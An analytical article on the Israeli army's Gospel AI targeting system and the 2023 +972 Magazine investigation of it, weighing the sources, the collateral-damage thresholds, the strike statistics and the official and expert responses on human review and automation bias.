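# The 2023 +972 Magazine report on the Gospel, the Israeli army's AI targeting system

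## How the Israeli army built a system for producing targets, up to October 2023

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is software that Israeli military intelligence uses to find places to bomb. It combines surveillance data from many sources and recommends targets, chiefly buildings, to human analysts. The army first used it in combat in May 2021, in the Gaza Strip, but it drew little attention abroad until 30 November 2023, nearly eight weeks into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October. That day, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’*, whose title quotes a former intelligence officer. According to the investigation, the Gospel was generating targets far faster than was previously possible, while the army had loosened its limits on expected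 civilian deaths. Both claims concern steps in a targeting procedure that predates the software.

### From intelligence to air strike

The Israel Defense Forces published a description of that procedure in June 2024 and revised it in October 2026. According to IDF (2024), the army first gathers intelligence from satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, informants, enemy documents and public material. An intelligence analyst studies the intelligence and proposes an object or a person as a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the proposal.

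Approved targets go into the target bank, a stock that an air force can draw on when fighting starts. People who had worked with the bank told The Washington Post, for its December 2024 history of the army's AI programme, that analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources and that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Entries can become outdated because people and weapons move. After a pre-war visit to the unit that runs the bank, The Jerusalem Post (2023) reported that staff check again close to the time of a strike that the military object is still there and that no civilians have moved in.

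Each target has a file that records what the target is, why it counts as military and how many civilians a strike is expected to kill. Israeli soldiers call this last number, the collateral damage estimate, by the Hebrew acronym NAZA. The army sets thresholds for it. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", units may strike every target whose file shows five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

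An operational commander, not the officer who identified the target, decides whether to strike. According to the army, the commander weighs legal, humanitarian and policy considerations as well as operational ones. Staff must take feasible precautions and assess each strike individually, never by category. That last rule is hard to reconcile with a directive that opens all files under a given number, unless the number is only a ceiling and each strike still gets a separate assessment.

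Two rules of war govern these steps. The first, distinction, forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Under the army's procedures, an object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. The second, proportionality, forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military gain.

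The proportionality rule sets no number for acceptable civilian deaths, and Israeli practice has varied considerably. In 2002 the air force bombed the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, killing him and 16 other people, most of them children. According to +972 Magazine, after the outcry the army used a much smaller bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003, and the leaders escaped. Accounts of later practice differ. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant. A source told +972 Magazine that in previous operations the limit for a senior figure was dozens of civilians.

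Analysts use the Gospel early in this chain, when they are looking for targets to propose. It is therefore a decision-support system, which IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, defines as technology that helps commanders and analysts make decisions. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself. The term "decision-support system" implies that a human must approve the target, but it doesn't specify how much checking comes before the approval.

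### The shortage of targets

In earlier Gaza wars, the air force struck targets faster than intelligence could replace them. Intelligence officers who served in those wars told +972 Magazine that in 2014 the air force made 100 to 200 strikes a day and had no targets of military value left after three weeks. The Jerusalem Post reported that targets ran out because the air force hit most of the high-quality ones in the first days, while Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, moved people and weapons out of places the army knew about.

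To fix this, the army set up the Targets Administrative Division in military intelligence in 2019 (some sources call it the targeting directorate or the targets centre). Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, writes in *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by RUSI, that the division was meant to build up a bank of militant targets before a war, so that there would be enough when one began.

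Much of the change in 2019 was organizational and had little to do with AI. Targeting staff had worked in scattered offices and phoned targets to other units, where someone might write the details down by hand and then retype them. Some intelligence units did not want to share their information. The Jerusalem Post found 200 targeting soldiers working in one place and sending most information electronically. Their average age was 24 or 25, and they had taken a three-month course. The newspaper also reported that AI had cut the time needed to "incriminate" a new target from 24 hours to three minutes. Officials later credited the gains in output to AI, but the gains came from both AI and the reorganization, and no public figure separates their effects.

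The speed also made junior militants worth looking for. In the newspaper's example, nobody before 2019 would have followed up a vague report placing a low-level Hamas member near a small green and orange wall, because the search would have taken too many resources. Now the unit could find him. The Jerusalem Post said this could mean more errors or lower standards, but that the army believed its standards were higher than ever. The account rests on a briefing by the unit itself, so it is good evidence of the army's aims but weak evidence of its accuracy. Still, an Israeli newspaper had already described the turn towards junior militants as an achievement before the war.

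### May 2021 and Kochavi's figures

The division's first large test was Operation Guardian of the Walls, which ran from 10 to 21 May 2021. (The Washington Post's history mistakenly puts it in June.) *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?* (Antebi, 2022) counts more than 1,500 targets attacked and notes the operation's nickname, "the first artificial intelligence war". The army coined the name, as Ahronheim reported that July in *The AI game changer*. The army had put all its data on armed groups in Gaza on one platform. It had gathered thousands of targets over the two years before the fighting, and it found hundreds more in real time with programs written by soldiers of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit.

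Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff during that war, gave the best-known figures for the change in June 2023, after he retired. He said in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. Once "this machine was activated" in 2021, he said, it generated 100 new ones a day, and the army attacked half of them. He did not explain why the army didn't attack the rest. Commanders may have rejected them, or the war may have ended first.

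Taken literally, going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is an increase of about 730 times. Other figures from the army and people close to it are much lower. According to Lappin, in *IDF Now Identifies "as Many Targets in a Month"*, Kochavi had claimed in November 2022 that a year's worth of targets now took a month or two, depending on the arena, a gain of six to twelve times. The Jerusalem Post's visitors heard of 10 targets per ten days before 2019 and about 100 since, a tenfold gain. Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world* reported that the researcher Liran Antebi later told a conference that the army generated 200 "quality targets" in the 12 days of the 2021 operation, a number that had once taken a full year. A commander from Unit 8200, in a talk that The Washington Post cites, credited data science with 450 of the targets hit.

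These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Kochavi's comparison covers only Gaza and sets a past year against days of open war, when fighters reveal themselves by firing rockets, so the figure of 730 is an artefact of the comparison. Antebi's count includes only targets of some unstated quality. Nobody has published the underlying lists or a definition of what counts as one target. A tenfold gain in routine work still looks well supported.

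Kochavi's figures also help explain two conflicting accounts of 2021. A senior officer boasted at the time that the new centre let the military fight for as long as it needed, with more and more new targets. But +972 Magazine's sources remembered the air force running out of targets after ten days, just as it had in 2014. If the air force was striking 100 to 200 targets a day and about 50 of those were new, the system slowed the depletion of the target bank but did not stop it.

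### What the Gospel takes in and puts out

According to the army, the Gospel merges data from separate datasets and suggests that an analyst look more closely at physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. The analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion and may not rely on the suggestion alone. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* (2023) quotes a statement of 2 November 2023 in which the army said the goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification.

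The Washington Post's informants, most of them anonymous, supplied more of the engineering. They described the Gospel as an umbrella over hundreds of smaller predictive algorithms, through which soldiers query a store of intelligence known as "the pool". Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had built the pool after units failed to share information in the 2006 Lebanon war. The inputs included:

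- signals from drones, F-35 aircraft and underground seismic monitors
- intercepted communications and years of satellite images
- phone numbers, social media profiles, known contacts, chat groups and internal documents

One image-recognition algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide signs of digging where it had buried a rocket. A former officer said that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. By this account, the tools produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military objects, which an analyst vets before a senior officer adds them to the target bank. +972 Magazine's sources say the outputs also include the homes of suspected militants. A separate system, Lavender, rates people.

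Outside analysts have had to guess at the rest. Sylvia, reasoning from what military software elsewhere could do, doubted that the Gospel could produce finished targets, since it would have to weigh the reliability of every item, combine data in many formats and perhaps estimate civilian deaths. He thought it likelier that the software flags areas of interest and that humans build the target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports a similar view from Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. The Washington Post's later reporting supports Sylvia on the human vetting, but its sources describe software that gives coordinates, which is more than flagging an area. A second analysis, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, explains that a machine-learning model would normally give a likelihood instead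 of a yes or no, and that this helps only if the analyst and commander understand how the model produced it.

The army has not published the algorithm, the training data or any error rate. One former official told The Washington Post that the idea was to train AI "to imitate the work of the targeting officer", which would mean learning from past human decisions, including mistaken ones. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank that the army briefed on its AI in 2021, found that analysts had discarded the intelligence they judged not to show a target. The training data therefore included examples of targets but lacked examples of things that merely resemble them, which a model needs to learn to reject such things.

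### Unit 8200 and the dispute over its intelligence

The officer most closely tied to the project is Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. *The Human-Machine Team* (Brigadier General Y.S, 2021), published in English under a pen name that year, argues that machines generate information from big data better than people do but cannot understand context and have no ethics, so the two should work as a team. There is solid evidence that Sariel wrote it. The contact address on the book's copyright page begins with "Yossi". *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) credited the commander of Unit 8200, without naming him, with the book's central idea. *Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail* (Davies and McKernan, 2024) later traced the book to a private Google account in Sariel's name.

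According to The Washington Post, Sariel wrote the book during a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington. He proposed target banks with the names, locations and behaviour of thousands of suspects, and predicted that machines could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. He also complained of a "human bottleneck" in wartime. In the passage quoted in +972 Magazine's 2024 investigation *Lavender*, the bottleneck lay both in finding new targets and in "decision-making to approve the targets". The approval bottleneck matters more, because the army's procedures place human judgement at that step. However, the book is a manifesto rather than a specification of the Gospel.

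Some people in the unit resisted Sariel's programme. Former commanders worried among themselves about a "religious attitude toward AI", two people told The Washington Post. By October 2023 engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice the share of a decade earlier. Its leaders had cut Arabic specialists and removed several commanders who seemed to resist the change. An internal audit found that some Arabic-processing tools missed key slang, and one tool proved less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the system could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit.

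Another complaint was that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, although analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official said. If that is right, the officers with the most authority over a target were less able than analysts to discount a weak source.

Two former senior commanders went further and blamed the focus on AI for Israel's surprise on 7 October. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaching the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. These critics were speaking in hindsight, some had opposed Sariel's reforms, and the failure had other causes. In his September 2024 resignation letter, Sariel conceded that the unit's detailed reporting on Hamas's plans had not overturned basic assumptions in the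 unit or among its partners (Israel Hayom, *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation*, 2024). The audits are firmer evidence, but they tested language tools, and no audit of the Gospel's own recommendations has become public.

The targeting division went into the war with several thousand identified targets in Gaza, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. It had never rehearsed a full-scale war against Hamas.

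## What the November 2023 report said and who its sources were

Yuval Abraham's article in +972 Magazine lists three factors that "appear to have contributed" to the destruction of the war's first weeks: wider permission to bomb places that were not distinctly military, looser limits on expected civilian deaths, and an AI system, the Gospel, that supplied the army with more targets than before. The first two are policy decisions that commanders could have made without any software, and they take up most of the article. Only one of its titled sections is mainly about the Gospel.

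### The seven sources

Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force, and named none of them. He also drew on Palestinian testimony, casualty figures from Gaza and the army's own statements. He told the American news programme Democracy Now! in *Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) that all seven had taken part in bombing campaigns in Gaza, in the current war or in 2014, 2021 or 2022. He also said his knowledge was "partial".

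Few of the article's claims rest on all seven people.

| Claim | Sources | Which war they spoke of |
|---|---|---|
| Target files on homes give the number of civilians a strike may kill | Five | The current war, according to Abraham |
| Power targets serve to put pressure on civilians | Three | Earlier wars |
| Commanders approved hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one Hamas commander | More than one, but only one quoted | The current war |
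| Under "Collateral Damage 5", units may strike every file marked five or less | One | Not stated |
| The army can now mark the home of any Hamas fighter | One | Earlier wars; he gave his understanding of the present |
| The Gospel makes possible a "mass assassination factory" with brief human review | One former officer | Not stated |
| Targeting staff feel judged by how many targets they produce | One, who worked in the Targets Administrative Division | Not stated |

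The claim with five sources is also the least surprising, because an army that applies the proportionality rule has to estimate civilian deaths before it strikes. But the claim makes it harder to attribute deaths in bombed homes to the army's ignorance.

Abraham told Democracy Now! that he had not spoken to anyone who had bombed power targets since 7 October. He inferred the change in practice from army statistics and from what happened to particular buildings.

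Not all the sources saw the war as the army's critics do. Several said that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians and tries to stop them from evacuating, and the officers agreed that it had built its tunnels to exploit the population above. In April 2025 Abraham described two kinds of people who talk to him, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's profile *+972 and Local Call*. Some had joined or rejoined the intelligence services after 7 October and came to believe that they were taking part in atrocities. Others saw nothing wrong with what they had done and spoke freely. Matching accounts from both groups would be stronger evidence than accounts from only one, but the 2023 article does not sort its sources this way.

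The military censor vetted the text before publication. The censor's approval does not confirm that a claim is true, and readers cannot see what the censor took out. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told GIJN's audience at the same festival that the outlets avoid investigating many things because they expect a ban.

### Power targets

The sources divided the places that Israeli aircraft struck in Gaza into roughly four categories:

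- tactical targets, such as armed cells, weapons stores, rocket launchers and headquarters
- underground targets, mainly tunnels, some of which run beneath homes that may collapse in a strike
- power targets, meaning high-rises in the middle of cities and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices
- family homes, which the army destroys in order to kill one resident whom it suspects of belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad

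The article concentrates on the last two. On 11 October 2023 the army's spokesman said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck since the start of the war, just under half, were power targets. The Times of Israel's *IAF hits Gaza on ‘unprecedented scale’; Strip’s power plant shuts down* (2023) gave the same two numbers from military data but described the 1,329 as multi-storey buildings containing Hamas assets, including war rooms. The count comes from the army itself, and the dispute is over why it bombed the buildings.

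Three people who had planned or carried out such strikes said the aim was to make civilians press Hamas to stop fighting. One described orders to look for high-rises with "half a floor" that could be attributed to Hamas, such as a spokesman's office or a meeting place. He understood the floor to be an excuse for bringing down the whole building. Another said that the army only hits high-rises that contain something it can define as military, but that the military value usually does not justify sending six planes to flatten a tower.

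Official statements from earlier wars support this account. In the last four days of the 2014 war, the air force bombed four large buildings. The security establishment said the strikes were meant to show Gazans that "nothing is immune anymore" and to push Hamas towards a ceasefire. After similar strikes in November 2018, an air force officer praised their effect on the other side and said they had killed no one. One of Abraham's sources, who had followed Hamas closely, thought the method had failed in 2021 because Hamas did not care about the buildings.

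The term "power targets" may not have meant the same thing in October 2023. The army struck nine power targets in the 11-day operation in 2021, all of them high-rises, and 1,329 in five days in October 2023, so it may well have begun to count smaller buildings too. It reported 312 in one Gaza City neighbourhood, Al-Furqan. Nobody has published a list of the 1,329, so the three sources' explanation may fit only some of them.

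The change with the clearest human cost concerned evacuation. In the past, sources said, the army attacked power targets only when they were empty. Clearing a tower took two to three hours: soldiers phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and checked drone footage to see that people were leaving. In October 2023 the air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that the army no longer used "roof knocking", a small warning strike on the roof, "where there is an enemy". +972 Magazine and Local Call found cases of residential towers that fell with people inside:

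- the Babel Building on 10 October, where ten people died, three of them journalists
- the 12-storey Al-Taj building on 25 October, where residents said that about 120 people lay under the ruins
- the eight-storey Al-Mohandseen building on 31 October, where journalists estimated more than 150 deaths

The last of these was in the part of Gaza that Israel had told people to flee to. +972 Magazine said it was assuming that the towers were power targets. The army did not answer the magazine's questions about specific strikes.

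If the assumption is right, it also affects the target files. A source with deep knowledge of the tactic said the people who compiled power targets were not concerned about civilian deaths because they assumed the number "would always be zero". A file written on that basis does not describe a strike on a full building. The army would need a new estimate of civilian deaths before the attack, and the article does not establish whether it made one in these three cases.

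### Family homes and the collateral damage threshold

The estimate is rarely zero for family homes, because the army waits until the suspect has gone inside. The air force may bomb only homes whose estimate is at or below the threshold. Under "Collateral Damage 5", it may bomb a home marked five but not one marked six. If commanders raise the threshold to ten, it may also bomb every home marked six to ten.

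The limit applies to each strike, with no cap on the total. A thousand strikes on homes whose files list five expected civilian deaths each would all comply, with 5,000 expected civilian deaths in total. Producing targets faster and loosening the limit therefore multiply each other's effect, because the first adds files and the second lets the air force use more of them.

A security official who had worked on targets in previous operations said the practice was stricter then. The army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing. Even when a home was labelled Collateral Damage 5, a low estimate, commanders approved the strike only if they knew that a senior Hamas commander lived there. He said that, "to my understanding", the army could now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank. Later testimony to other organisations, which The Washington Post cites,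 put the accepted number of civilian deaths for a low-level member well above five.

The article describes a far larger increase in the number of civilian deaths permitted when the target was a senior figure. Sources discussed a case in which the military command knowingly approved the killing of hundreds of civilians in an attempt to assassinate one top Hamas commander. One of them said the limit had risen from dozens in previous operations to hundreds. The passage gives no name, date or place, so readers in 2023 could not check it.

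Another source said that targeting became less precise after 7 October. He said a senior intelligence officer told his staff that the goal was to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible, and that the army then sometimes fired at the approximate location of a mobile phone because finding a more exact one would have taken a little more work. A vague location also makes an estimate of civilian deaths less reliable, because the estimate depends on knowing which building the bomb will hit.

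The article states that it has no data on how many militants were killed or wounded in strikes on homes, but it describes individual cases. On 10 October, a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not there at the time. On 22 October, a strike in Deir al-Balah killed 21 relatives of the journalist Ahmed Alnaouq, none of them militants. Abraham discloses that Alnaouq is his close friend and colleague.

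Such cases show that some strikes on homes killed no militant, but not how often this happened or why. The army may have had the wrong house, the suspect may have left, or the army may have been targeting a tunnel underneath. The article names tunnel strikes as another likely cause of family deaths.

### The casualty comparisons

By 23 November, when a temporary ceasefire began, Gaza's Hamas-run Government Media Office had counted 14,800 deaths. About 6,000 were children and 4,000 were women, together more than 67 percent. The Israeli army estimated that it had killed between 1,000 and 3,000 militants. Subtracting that estimate from the total would mean that civilians made up 80 to 93 percent of the dead. However, Israeli media reported that the Gaza count left out some militants whose bodies lay under rubble or in tunnels, so the true share could be lower.

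According to UN data up to 11 November, when the death toll stood at 11,078, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in 2014. At least 3,120 of the dead, or 28 percent, belonged to those 312 families. *Key figures on the 2014 hostilities*, from the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), gives a 2014 death toll of 2,251. Total deaths therefore rose about fivefold, while the number of families that lost ten or more members rose about fifteenfold. One would expect the bombing of occupied homes to concentrate deaths within families in this way.

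The two counts may not be fully comparable. For 2014, OCHA lists 142 families that lost three or more members in the same incident. The 2023 figures cover losses over the whole campaign, so several strikes could have hit one extended family. The article does not specify whether its figure of 20 families for 2014 counts losses from a single incident or over the whole campaign.

Two other comparisons are weaker. +972 Magazine writes that 606 people died in 2014 as members of families whose homes were bombed, and calls this about a quarter of the civilian deaths. It is about a quarter of all Palestinian deaths, but 41 percent of the 1,462 civilian deaths that OCHA counted. This error understates how much bombing of homes there already was in 2014. The article also compares 93 babies who died in bombed homes in 2014 with 286 on a Health Ministry list from October 2023, but the second figure covers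 deaths from any cause in the war.

### What the sources said about the Gospel

According to the sources, the Gospel automatically recommends attacks on suspected militants' homes in real time, using more data than "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could process. The article also reports that similar automated systems help calculate expected casualties, which would mean that software helps both to propose a strike and to produce the estimate used to decide whether it may go ahead.

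The sources linked the system to junior militants because most senior Hamas officials go into tunnels when fighting starts, leaving lower-ranked members above ground. There are many of these members, since Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000, and faster searching had already made them worth looking for.

The former officer behind the title phrase said that a person looks at the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". He did not say how many minutes reviewers spent or how many recommendations they rejected. Someone who had worked in the Targets Administrative Division said that staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had no time to examine any of them in depth, and felt judged by how many they generated. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the army's rule that an analyst must independently examine the basis of every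 suggestion. But judging staff by output is a management choice, and it could have happened in an office without AI.

None of the sources who discussed power targets mentioned the Gospel. They described people looking for a link between a tower and Hamas, a practice dating back to at least 2014, five years before the division existed. The article connects the software to the targeting of family homes and to the overall number of targets.

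### What the strike totals can show

Abraham infers the link between the Gospel and the overall number of targets. In 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of valuable targets within weeks. He asks why this had not happened after nearly two months of much heavier bombing, and suggests that the answer "may lie" in the Gospel. His figures come mostly from the IDF, whose *Operational Update* (2023) of 10 November put the number of targets struck at more than 15,000.

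| War | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The army was striking about three times as many targets a day as in 2021, and for more than three times as long. Kochavi had claimed 100 new targets a day for 2021, a rate that would yield 3,500 in 35 days, less than a quarter of the 15,000 total. Ynetnews reported in early November that the targeting division was producing about 150 a day, which would yield 5,250 and leave 9,750 that must have come from somewhere else.

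Part of the remainder came from the pre-war target bank, which held several thousand entries, and part came from soldiers on the ground. The IDF's *Record Time* (2023), dated 11 November, says that aircraft had struck about 5,000 targets with the help and direction of ground forces since the invasion began. If the bank held 4,000 targets, adding those 5,000 and 150 new targets a day gives 14,250, close to the army's total. On these assumptions, the strike rate does not require a dramatic jump in the Gospel's output.

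The sum is only an illustration, because the parts overlap. Brumfiel (2023) reported in NPR's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that the army could send the division's targets straight to ground commanders through a phone app, so some of the 5,000 may have begun as Gospel recommendations. A senior intelligence official described the target bank very differently in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), saying that 90 percent of the targets hit through the work of AI and hundreds of intelligence staff were found and struck in real time. If that share held for all 11,000 targets, the army would have found nearly 370 new ones a day, more than twice the rate in Ynetnews. The official may have meant only the ground invasion, or may have counted targets that troops found themselves.

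Abraham told Democracy Now! that Israel was now creating targets faster than it could bomb them. The article attributes a similar statement to an official who spoke before the war, when the army usually made 100 to 200 strikes a day. At 429 strikes a day, a division that produced 150 targets a day was falling behind. Two people familiar with the operation later told The Washington Post that the target bank ran low and that the army used the Gospel to refill it. Their account supports Abraham's main inference, that the software helped keep the bombing going, but not the claim that targets were being created faster than they could be bombed.

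Even a complete account of the strikes would not show how many targets the Gospel proposed, because commanders may reject a recommendation or never get to it. Breaking Defense (2024) also pointed out that the army does not define what it means by a target. The army dropped 6,000 bombs on fewer than 2,700 targets in the first five days, or more than two per target. According to Brumfiel, about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 came from the Gospel. The same share of 15,000 targets would be 2,000, but there is no evidence that the share stayed the same.

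The figure of 12,000 targets has caused particular confusion. In early November 2023 Ynetnews wrote that the targeting division had struck over 12,000 targets. Abraham told his American interviewer that the division had created 12,000 with AI tools during the war, and The Washington Post later wrote that the army had announced that the Gospel helped it bomb 12,000. Over the 27 days to 2 November, 12,000 is 444 a day, almost exactly the pace of all Israeli strikes at the time. So the figure is probably the army's total for the whole campaign, including targets that analysts had found before the war and fighters soldiers had spotted in front of them.

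## How the army, governments and experts responded in 2023 and 2024

### The army's statements

The army announced the system on 2 November 2023, four weeks before +972 Magazine published its investigation. The army's statement, which Defense Mirror noted the foreign press had largely missed, described automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace". A senior intelligence official added that the strikes caused great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants. The safeguard the army described was a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and a person's own identification. Sylvia pointed out in his first commentary for RUSI that the army did not explain what happens when the two disagree. It also did not explain whether analysts see the recommendation before they make their own identification. If they do, a match proves little, because the analyst may have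 just accepted the software's recommendation.

Senior officers had described the bombing in less careful terms, in remarks that were not about software. The army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said that aircraft had attacked entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner", but that they always had a legitimate military target.

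The army replied to the investigation in general terms, telling +972 Magazine that it follows international law, that it attacks only military targets, and that Hamas uses civilians as human shields and fights from hospitals, mosques, schools and UN buildings. It said it had warned residents through more than 25,000 live phone conversations and millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets. These totals do not show whether anyone phoned the people in a particular tower. In the reply, as the magazine printed it, the army did not address the collateral damage thresholds, the approval of hundreds of civilian deaths to kill one commander, the purpose of power targets or the Gospel. Two weeks later, the army also did not directly answer NPR's questions about the Gospel, Brumfiel reported.

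The army responded at greater length in April 2024, after +972 Magazine published its second investigation, on Lavender. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that its legal policy had not changed during the war and that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and it rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. On thresholds, it said only that staff assess each strike individually, which does not rule out a ceiling for each class of target.

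The army's denial about prediction conflicts with its own publicity. According to the campaign organisation Human Rights Watch, the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a presentation in February 2023 on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* also presents the denial alongside an intelligence official's 2021 boast that Israel had won its first "AI war".

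The IDF published its paper on data technologies on 18 June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026, so the current wording may differ from the 2024 version. According to the paper, the analyst's check and the intelligence officer's approval are part of a standard operating procedure that all intelligence officers must follow. The army says the tools do not replace the analyst or create new intelligence.

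In the same paper, the army rejects as "completely false" media claims that its systems select targets autonomously and that it uses them for unlawful strikes. But the 2023 investigation did not claim that the Gospel worked without people. Its sources said that a person checked every target but did not have to spend long on it. The army has given no figure for how long these checks take, as the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska noted in *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), a survey of expert responses for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

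The army also changed its wording. In November 2023 it said that automatic tools produced targets, but in the later paper it said they cannot "generate targets on their own". Both statements can be true if "target" meant a proposal in 2023 and an approved entry in the target bank in the paper. By December 2024 the army had also told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage", but it published no comparison of strikes planned with and without them.

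### Deference to the machine

The Guardian covered the story on 1 December 2023, a day after +972 Magazine. It reported that the targeting division had identified 12,000 targets, the same figure as in the headline of Ynetnews' November report. It added details about software that tracks how many civilians remain in an area.

Marta Bo, a legal researcher, warned that the people reviewing the Gospel's output were at risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 feared that reviewers would become "cogs" in a mechanised process. Human Rights Watch later cited studies, some of military systems, in which people kept relying on automated outputs even when other information contradicted them.

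Some of the system's defenders acknowledge this risk. Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser to the army, wrote with three co-authors in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) that talk of a "mass assassination factory" rests on misunderstandings of how armies work and what AI can do. Commanders may disregard the Gospel's recommendations and must authorise every target. But the four also thought that automation bias was hard to avoid in heavy fighting. Mimran had already told Brumfiel that officers under pressure may decide that life "will be much easier if we flow with the machine". He also says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject proposed targets and send them back. If so, review is more than a formality in some cases, but he gave no rejection rate.

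Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, estimated in Opinio Juris how much time the army's lawyers had to check each target. He started from an army count of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that the command responsible for Gaza had at most about 50 lawyers, and Elliott assumed that ten of them were checking targets at any one time. He concluded that diligent review was implausible at that pace.

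Elliott's numbers would still allow some review, however. Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each. At the rate implied by the army's other count, 2,687 targets in five days, they would have about 27 minutes. That is little time for a decision about an occupied apartment block, but far more than the 20 seconds that sources later described for Lavender.

A similar calculation for the targeting division is even less alarming. The Jerusalem Post had reported that 200 soldiers worked on targeting before the war, and Ynetnews put wartime output at about 150 targets a day, so each target would have had more than one soldier's working day on average. The source who said that the division's staff had no time to go deep into a target could still be right, since most of that labour may have gone into searching for targets and very little into checking them.

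Cox, a former US military lawyer, criticized Elliott's reasoning in a published reply. Cox had reviewed thousands of target files and sometimes prevented mistakes, but said that no army can have a lawyer review every file in a large war. He added that formal collateral damage estimates are for pre-planned strikes, and that troops who need help urgently use a shorter procedure or none. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so few of the first week's targets can have been urgent.

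Cox's argument fits the ground invasion better. In one case that Ynetnews described, a sensor spotted an anti-tank squad aiming at Israeli soldiers, and within six minutes staff had located the squad and assigned a jet. Those soldiers could have died if the check had taken longer. A family home doesn't move, so staff can examine most of the evidence about it before the suspect comes back. They would then be uncertain only about who else is inside.

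### Faulty data or full knowledge

Careful review helps only if the information being reviewed is sound. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch argued that four Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked breaking the rule of distinction and the duty to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The four were the Gospel, Lavender, a tool that alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, and one that monitors evacuation.

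Its most concrete evidence concerns how the army tracked evacuation. The army divided Gaza into 620 blocks on a map and coloured each one by how far residents had left, using mobile phone locations among other data. Phone masts give only a rough position, and Israel had cut the electricity that people needed to charge their phones, so a home could look empty when its residents' phones were dead. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch also found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used these data, but if planners relied on them to estimate collateral damage, the estimate in a target file could be badly wrong even when the target was genuine.

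The case against the Gospel itself relies more on inference. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, the technique it attributes to the tool in the Unit 8200 presentation. With this technique, developers give a model some confirmed examples, in this case known military sites, and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The model then searches the pool for sites that resemble the confirmed examples. Because no buildings are labelled as ordinary, developers cannot directly measure how often the model flags an ordinary building by mistake. The theory fits the earlier finding that analysts had thrown away the intelligence they rejected, but no document confirms that the Gospel uses this technique.

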